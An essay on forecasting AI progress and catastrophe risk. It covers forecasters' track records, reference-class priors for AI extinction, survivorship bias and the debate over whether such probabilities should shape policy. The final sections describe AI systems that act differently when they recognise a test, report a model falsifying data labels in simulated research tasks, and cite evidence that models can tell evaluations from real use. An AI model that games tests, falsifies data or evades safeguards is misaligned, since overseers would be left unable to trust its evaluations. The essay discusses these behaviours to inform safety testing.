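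The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, a change the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. But OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted.

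Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, during 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. According to a note beneath that article, the model solved five of 15 problems, while the previous leaders had solved three between them. With 15 problems, the typical error from chance is about 12 percentage points, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was, though the score was still far above the forecast for 2026.

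Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI progress over 18 months from several groups and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress, AI experts did so a little less, and AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but it reached 94% by September.

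However, scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates look more common than they are. A forecast for December 2026 can prove too low in any earlier month, but it can't prove too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may yet prove too high. This bias can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

One disputed forecast concerns when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The panel's median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median expert in 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July 2026 the benchmark's makers announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. De Neufville found this plausible from his own experience of competing against AI, which he describes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).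 Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Matching an old score is also not the same as beating it, so the 2028 forecast could still be right.

Forecasters did better on AI's effect on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and they were right. The slow spread of earlier technologies was a good guide to AI's economic effects so far, but a poor guide to its test scores.

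### Did base rates cause the underestimates?

Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, and most technologies improve gradually, so base rates might explain the errors. Some published reasoning fits this explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. He expected self-driving cars to spread slowly because companies have to deal with regulations city by city. That is a sensible use of history, but it concerns how people adopt AI, not how capable it becomes.

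The same interview covers the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which a foundation offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one in 25 years, or about 4% a year, which suggests roughly an 8% chance of a solution in any two-year period. Todd had put the chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027 at 7%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. The base rate came from years when only people were working on the problems, so it couldn't reflect how quickly AI was improving. Todd's figure was also low because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

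AI's own record is also a reference class, and usually a better one for questions about capability, but a forecaster who uses it has to decide how far back to look. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when a panel of experts and superforecasters began forecasting where it would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

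The number of months it takes the figure to double shows what the experts were assuming:

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(final length / starting length)

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 8.4 / log₂(3.4/1.5), or about seven months, which matches the average METR had found for 2019 to 2025. Todd predicted 6 hours, which implies doubling about every four months, close to the faster rate since 2024. Both forecasts fit AI's own trend, but over different periods. Todd says that early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two rates. Expecting a return to the long-run average, though usually wise, was wrong in this case.

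He also admits to the simpler mistake of treating scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Two and a half years after the start, it will be at 12% if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but at 64% if it keeps doubling. Doubling can't continue past 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, and some respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed seem to have expected this to happen too late on SWE-Bench Verified. They predicted 88%, noting that scores on earlier benchmarks had risen quickly once they began to climb, but the actual score was 81%.

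Other respondents used no reference class. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many had not extended the existing trend. They described the tasks as hard, or expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Better use of past data would have improved these forecasts, but not the ones for revenue, where many people did extend the trend. They assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

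No experiment has isolated the effect of base rates on AI forecasts. The explanations for the underestimates suggest that some came from relying on slow-moving reference classes and others from extending trends that then sped up. On the questions examined so far, extending AI's recent trend would generally have produced better forecasts than relying on the broad history of technology, except for questions about AI's effects on the economy.

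### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were mainly AI safety researchers, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

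Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be unusually important, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in seminars. Every two weeks, each participant joined a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

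The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small change had other causes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Only one mentioned a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the two sides could describe each other's arguments well. Nor did the sceptics think that AI would stay weak. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically useful mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow:

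- **Timing.** The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.
- **Goals.** The concerned group thought AI systems were more likely to develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- **Difficulty.** The sceptics thought that killing every human would remain hard even for very advanced AI. But this accounts for only part of the gap, because the groups also gave 1% and 32% for AI killing more than 60% of people.
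- **Response.** The sceptics had more confidence that society would deal with the danger in time.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. One group gave a 30% chance, and the other a 40% chance, to a wider set of very bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery.

The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One reason the effect is so small is that a consistent forecaster has already taken both possible answers into account:

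P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.37% and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the original 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%). Even after a "yes", the sceptic's estimate would be far below the concerned group's. Progress on many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either side, so neither would have expected the benchmark surprises of the following years to settle the argument.

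### The burden of proof

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. This reference class is very broad and contains mostly uneventful years. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. This class is closer to the feared event, but it contains essentially one intelligent newcomer, so it works more as an analogy than as a basis for estimating frequencies.

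Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. One listed things that had never happened, such as a technology killing everyone or supply chains running without people. On this view, the sceptics could point to the past, while the concerned group needed a longer argument to explain why the future would be different. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests the case is weak.

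A third reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's views left out one of its points, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Starting from the requirements for survival rather than those for extinction can change the estimate greatly. To use invented numbers, if extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is about 67%. A rule that longer arguments deserve less trust can't settle the matter, because each side thinks the other's view is the one that needs a long chain of events.

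The warning about persuasion deserves some weight, because people who work on AI risk have reasons to want their work to matter. But the sceptics built their track records mostly on questions about the next year or two, and the superforecasters had been slower than the other group to anticipate progress in AI.

### Can short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of several long-run risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass all human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. These results don't prove that short-term accuracy and long-term views are unrelated, because only some of the tournament's 38 questions were about AI and accuracy differed too little between groups to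 allow much comparison.

The superforecasters' misses are a good reason to discount their 2022 forecasts of when AI would gain particular abilities. They are a much weaker reason to reject a low estimate of extinction risk, because the sceptics of 2023 expected very capable AI and still thought extinction unlikely. The experts' better forecasts of test scores don't show that they can judge whether a capable system would kill everyone, and nobody has a track record on that question. Superforecasters have also changed their expectations, and by spring 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

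The tournament's next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so another four years may do little to show which group forecasts better.

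## Can past frequencies give a probability of an AI catastrophe?

If track records can't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, we can rely less on forecasters' judgement and count past cases instead. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of frequencies that might bear on superhuman AI, in order to set a prior, a starting estimate that people can adjust for what they know about AI itself. The prior for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the reference classes.

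### Five reference classes, five answers

Five of the classes have figures for extinction. Each figure in the table is an average of several estimates for the first 50 years of superhuman AI, with more weight on the estimates Freitas-Groff found more plausible.

| Reference class | What the estimate measures | Average over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from causes such as a biological attack | 0.005% |
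| AI incidents | Chance that AI kills eight billion people, extrapolated from reported accidents | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Share of cars, medicines and meat with a serious fault | 2.3% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction per invention | 3.9% |
| More capable species | Share of animal species that a more capable newcomer wipes out | 6.7% |

The last average is more than 1,000 times the first. Combining the classes doesn't remove the problem, because the result also depends on the type of average. An ordinary average gives about 4%, and a geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives about 0.03%. Suppose two classes give 10% and 0.001%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, because the smaller number adds almost nothing, while their geometric average is about 0.1%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the classes is right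 but doesn't know which. The geometric average makes more sense if every class is a rough measurement of the same thing.

Freitas-Groff's 50-year period starts when superhuman AI arrives, so it would end in 2070 only if superhuman AI had arrived in 2020. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a time span and assumptions. It also warns against treating the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors in many places.

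**Product defects.** More than half of American car models had a recall within 50 years of production, and about 8% had one for a fault that could kill. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons. Freitas-Groff put the chance that a defect in meat kills the person who eats it at about 2 in 10 billion. The recall rate could apply to superhuman AI if any serious flaw would be fatal, and the meat figure could apply if people would survive nearly all such flaws. Recall rates rise when a society becomes stricter about safety, so a high rate doesn't always mean that products are dangerous. Freitas-Groff gives product defects little weight as a reference class.

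**Known extinction threats.** People have argued that many things besides superhuman AI could kill everyone, and researchers have estimated the danger from some of them. The highest estimate in this reference class is a 0.056% chance of extinction from bioterrorism over 50 years, which assumes one attack a year, each with about a 1 in 90,000 chance of killing everyone. But no biological attack has killed close to eight billion people, so even this figure comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. Freitas-Groff expects this class to give estimates that are too low for AI, mainly because an AI system, unlike an accident, might pursue a goal.

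**More capable species.** About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans spread around the world. Other apes have caused no known extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides the human figure by the number of species that might count as intelligent newcomers. Dividing 50% by the eight great ape species gives about 6%, and dividing it by 450 primate species gives about 0.1%. A count by genus, the next grouping up, starts from 67%, and dividing by the four great ape genera gives about 17%. These figures all describe the same extinctions, but they differ because one can compare superhuman AI with humans, with an average ape or with an average primate.

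The details of the extinctions complicate the class further. Humans seem to have wiped out between 62% and 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside them. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* follows a scientific review that attributes most of the Eurasian extinctions to climate change, so some of these cases may not belong in the class. Freitas-Groff's estimate also depends on how fast an AI would act. It gives half the weight to an AI that acts at the speed of a biological species and so causes essentially no extinctions in 50 years. The other half goes to an AI that does as much computation in those 50 years as in all of human history, and does all of its damage in that time. This weighting is an inside-view judgement about AI, and it halves the estimate.

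People also fear outcomes other than extinction. Freitas-Groff separately estimated what share of humanity's resources AI would come to control, and the results ranged from 5% to 60%. These are higher than the extinction estimates because humans, governments and companies have all taken over large shares of the world's resources without wiping out most of those who were there before. But AI's share could include resources controlled by systems that people direct and benefit from, so these figures aren't probabilities of disaster.

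### Zero extinctions in 81 inventions

For the inventions class, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of them caused extinction. The published percentages imply that 81 inventions were picked.

A record of zero in 81 doesn't show that the risk is zero. The usual way to estimate it is to combine the record with a starting belief:

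estimate = (a + extinctions) / (a + b + cases)

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the starting belief, which statisticians call a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. This prior works roughly as if the forecaster had already seen *a* extinctions and *b* harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff set both to 0.5, a common choice for someone who claims to know nothing in advance, so the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.61% per invention.

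The calculation used for rare drug side effects, with a cut-off of 1% instead of 5%, shows how high the risk could be. If the risk per invention were above 5.53%, a run of 81 harmless inventions would be less than 1% likely. The record therefore counts against a risk of 20% per invention, but is consistent with a risk of 3% or one in a million.

All of this depends on what counts as a case. Freitas-Groff also grouped the inventions into broad categories, of which the percentages imply nine. With nine cases the estimate rises to 0.5/10, or 5%, and the 1% test rules out only risks above 40%. The starting belief matters just as much:

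| Starting belief | Estimate before any cases | With 9 cases | With 81 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5.0% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.10% | 0.012% |

Among the estimates that use data, the highest is about 750 times the lowest, even though both draw on the same history. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the inventions estimate as an upper bound, because it starts from 50% and ignores other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived.

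The formula also treats every invention as equally informative. If a device could never have killed everyone, its harmless record is almost no evidence about one that could. Yet adding another 81 such devices to the list would cut the estimate from 0.61% to 0.31%. To prevent this, someone has to judge which inventions could have killed everyone, which requires the kind of detailed argument that counting was supposed to replace.

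### What survivors can't observe

Nobody could ever have counted anything but zero human extinctions, because an extinction would leave nobody to do the counting. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the resulting bias with a simple model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe and Q the probability that humans or their ancestors survive it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is:

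PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it, only about 9% of the worlds that still had humans would have the catastrophe in their past. Survivors who estimated its probability from their own history would badly underestimate it. If humans had no chance of surviving the catastrophe, survivors would never find one in their past, however likely it was.

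In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to estimate a limit on the extinction rate from natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Even at 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of extinction over 50 years is less than 0.06%.

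Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then corrected for the time humans needed to develop the ability to study their past. In their simplest model, that ability appears by chance at a constant rate, and the correction always raises the upper limits by less than a factor of two. This is because if extinction rates were very high, the few lucky species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history, whereas humans have a long one. The record becomes nearly worthless only if science always takes the same time to develop, close to 200,000 years, which they find implausible because evolution and culture both involve luck.

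This gives some support to the inventions estimate. Scientists already existed when the threatening inventions of the past few centuries appeared, and those inventions could have killed them. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' models, survival after scientists exist counts fully as evidence. Someone who rejects this reasoning and ignores human survival altogether has only the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a 50% chance of extinction. But the long record of survival is little evidence about AI either way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that it provides no guarantee against risks our ancestors never faced, including nuclear and biological weapons.

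This bias affects the record of smaller disasters much less, because most people survive them. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, history should contain some that killed a tenth or a hundredth of humanity.

### From small disasters to large ones

Asteroids show how small events can support an estimate for a large one. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. In a simplified example, suppose asteroids at least 10 metres across hit the Earth once every ten years, and the rate falls with the square of the diameter. Asteroids at least a kilometre across, 100 times as wide, would then hit 10,000 times less often, or about once every 100,000 years.

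The second step is to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists use data from nuclear tests and some physics to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The same physical laws apply to small and large rocks, so the calculation can be trusted well beyond the observed cases. The Moon also has a record of impacts that doesn't depend on anyone on Earth surviving them.

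Human disasters follow a rougher pattern. Steinhardt counted 11 wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives a probability of about 2% a year. A disaster that kills ten times the share of people is roughly a tenth as likely, so one that kills 10% should have a probability of about 0.2% a year. This second figure comes mainly from extending the pattern, because Steinhardt's list contains only two disasters of that size in about 2,250 years, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Those two give a rate closer to 0.1% a year, and both happened before 1500.

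Extending the same curve to the death of everyone would give 0.02% a year, or 1% over 50 years. That rate can't have held throughout human history, because humans would have had essentially no chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Killing the last few people is presumably much harder than the curve implies. A pattern that holds fairly well for events that kill 1% to 10% of people therefore fails somewhere between 10% and 100%, where nobody has data.

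For AI the data are weaker still. Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents, of which at most a few dozen, and more reasonably fewer than ten, involved AI systems killing people. Freitas-Groff fitted several standard curves to the number of deaths and got very different results. The estimated yearly chance of eight billion deaths was zero with a normal distribution (the bell curve) and as high as 1 in 10,000 with a Pareto distribution, which allows for far more extreme events. Freitas-Groff considers the method ill-suited to the problem, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

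A Pareto curve shows why so few incidents can't settle the matter. Among incidents that kill at least one person, the chance of more than x deaths is:

P(more than x deaths) = 1 / x^α

A smaller α means that very large disasters are more common. With α = 1, the chance that a deadly incident kills eight billion people is 1 in 8 billion, and with α = 0.5 it is about 1 in 90,000. To tell the two apart, we could count the incidents that killed more than ten people. Out of ten deadly incidents, we'd expect one to kill that many if α = 1 and about three if α = 0.5. Chance could easily produce three instead of one, so a couple of accidents would change the extinction estimate by a factor of almost 90,000.

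*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer for each unit of use while the largest losses grow. A typical incident in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, an American solar company was suing Google, saying that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If the largest losses keep growing, the average loss so far will understate the average to come.

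Large AI incidents may also differ in kind from small ones, whereas large and small asteroids do damage in the same way. An AI system that invents a refund policy has little in common with one that escapes its operators' control. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system whose behavior changes suddenly when a fluctuation pushes it past a threshold. Under some conditions, such jumps produce a few extreme losses among many ordinary ones. The result is mathematical, and Perrier doesn't show that real AI systems have such thresholds. If they do, years of minor incidents could reveal very little about what happens after a system crosses one.

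### Attempts since 2025

Some newer work borrows numbers from other fields until AI has enough of its own. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that replaces ordinary machines with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts with the known failure record of the old machines, adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, and updates both as the robots build up a record:

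chance of a given loss = (1 − ε) × chance from the old record + ε × chance from the extreme-failure curve

This is a good way to estimate routine losses, because the warehouse will soon have thousands of real outcomes to check the estimates against. The estimate of catastrophic losses depends almost entirely on ε and the shape of the second curve, which Perrier leaves to expert judgement. So a borrowed record helps least with the rarest and most harmful failures.

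In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry, that the worst AI disasters may be ones nobody has thought of. They call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Their proposal is based on a practice in terrorism insurance. The US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across a particular part of Atlanta, which has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write similarly detailed scenarios of AI disasters and that a separate team of insurance experts estimate how likely and costly each would be.

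If the experts give one such scenario a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $500 billion, it adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. An estimate based only on history would have left it out. Keeping the teams separate should also stop people from giving a scenario a high probability just because they wrote it. The method is better at finding missing dangers than at measuring them, since the probabilities still come from the experts' judgement.

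Other recent estimates come from judgement rather than a count of cases. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15%.

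We can roughly check the last figure against Steinhardt's record. At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one such disaster between 2026 and 2100 is about 14%, and at 0.1% a year it is about 7%. The experts' total is therefore not extreme by historical standards. But they attribute most of it to AI, and the historical disasters were wars, famines and epidemics, so we can't use the record to check AI's share.

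*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from 241 AI models. The estimates centred on a 10% probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The models learned from human writing, which includes many published guesses at this probability, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is correct.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

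Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. The first is to count similar cases, but they think that past extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as scientists do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. People have tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how much computation the brain performs, but these predictions rely on shaky assumptions and don't address loss of control.

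That leaves personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament even well-informed people's estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, but they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. If it banned the open release of AI models because of such a forecast, for example, it would harm companies and users based on a number that nobody could explain.

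Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the probability estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside biases that would make the estimates too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That political principle is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

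Freitas-Groff had already answered part of this case. People may disagree about which class is best, but some are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a given probability. Nearly all of the classes give probabilities well below 50%, so someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not has to rely on the fate of the megafauna or on arguments specific to AI. Most also give probabilities far above the tiny ones that people dismiss as a trick of arithmetic. Comparing the classes in this way is reasonable, but it can't rule out a very low risk, because a different prior would have cut the estimate based on inventions fiftyfold.

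### Can scoring reveal an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that if a forecaster systematically overestimates the risks from very rare events, nobody could tell from the forecaster's record.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, while G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scores better under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take around a trillion.

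The numbers are this large because F and G answer different questions. One of them will get easier questions by luck, and that luck swamps the tiny difference in skill. A tournament would give both the same questions, and then their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. Writing ε for G's minimum of 0.01, a rough calculation for the logarithmic score gives:

- F's average advantage per question ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025
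- variance of that advantage ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025
- questions needed ≈ 1.645² × variance / advantage² ≈ 110,000

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. The same method gives about 80,000 questions for the Brier score. Both numbers are far smaller than a hundred million but still far too large to be practical, since the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions.

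F and G give identical answers to 99% of those 110,000 questions, though, so about 1,100 would be enough if the organisers could ask only about events with a true probability below 1%. The thought experiment also tests a mild exaggeration, since G gives these events a 1% chance and their true probabilities average 0.5%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the probability of that result, assuming their forecasts are right, is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

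A forecaster's record can show that they overestimate the probability of unlikely events if it includes a few hundred forecasts of such events. Tournaments could include more of these questions, such as whether a particular stable government will fall within a month. But doing well on 300 of them would show little about a forecaster's ability to predict extinction caused by AI, because the causes are so different. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes is stronger than their argument about scoring.

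### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also claim that restrictions would make the risk worse. A reader of their essay replied that nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

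Another reader raised a problem that affects both high and low estimates. The natural baseline for asteroid risk is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. A forecaster who says 5% may be assuming a lot of safety work or very little, and a government needs to know which before it can judge what extra work would achieve.

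*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) agrees that AI extinction has no precedents or close analogies, and asks instead how high a probability a well-meaning planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A similar calculation works for a single safety measure:

break-even probability = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × value of avoiding the harm)

Suppose a government values avoiding extinction at $1,000 trillion, or about $125,000 for each person alive. A restriction on AI that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. A research programme that costs $1 billion and removes the same share is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.001%. These values are invented, and a higher value on human survival would lower both thresholds. With these values, any of Freitas-Groff's five averages would justify the research programme,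 but only three would also justify the restriction.

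## Does an AI system's ability to pursue goals break the comparison?

Counting past failures helps to predict future ones only if the causes stay the same. A valve that sticks once in 10,000 uses will stick about as often whether or not an inspector is watching, and it cannot act to bypass the backup valve. Engineers rely on these assumptions when they treat failures as random. The assumptions may not hold for an AI system with agency, meaning the capacity to choose actions toward an objective, including in situations its designers did not foresee.

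The argument from agency has four steps:

1. Engineers measure how often something fails under test and assume that it will fail about as often in use.
2. A system that chooses actions toward an objective chooses them partly by their likely results, which can depend on what its overseers do.
3. Adding a safeguard, or just watching, can therefore change how often the system fails and in what way.
4. A failure rate from one set of conditions may then be wrong for another, even if the testers made no mistakes.

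For a valve, P(failure | watched) = P(failure | unwatched). For a system that chooses its actions, the two can differ by any amount.

An AI system can work against a safeguard without being conscious or malicious. It may be pursuing the user's own objective, as when an AI agent is told to finish a task and a safeguard stands in the way. This doesn't mean that failures are likely. Agency can also make a system safer. For example, a pilot who loses both engines can look for a river to land on.

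### What a clean test proves

If a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in testing is below about 0.1%, as with a drug trial of 3,000 patients. That rate applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way there as it does in tests.

To see how much this matters, imagine a system that never fails when it takes a situation for a test, and otherwise fails at a fixed rate. Let r be the share of tests it recognises and f the share of real uses it mistakes for tests. After n tests without a failure:

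failure rate in use < (3/n) × (1 − f)/(1 − r)

If f is close to zero, a system that recognises half of the 3,000 tests could have a failure rate of up to 0.2% in use. At 90% recognition the limit is 1%, and at 99% it is about 10%. The developer could bring the limit at 90% recognition back down to 0.1% by running 30,000 tests. A system that recognised every test could pass them all and still fail every time in real use. In that case more tests of the same kind would not help, and the developer would need more realistic ones.

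A clean test result can also fail to hold under other conditions for simpler reasons. AI companies publish a safety report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, counted how often the model falsified data labels. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 0.015%. With the basic instructions, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that upper limit. Changing the prompt was enough to change the rate, whether or not the model suspected a test.

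### Can models recognise tests?

In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that used invented scenarios to give its model Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity to commit crimes such as blackmail (quoted in Willison 2025). The model's responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real situation.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. The score is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The models made these judgments when asked, and the study doesn't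 show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

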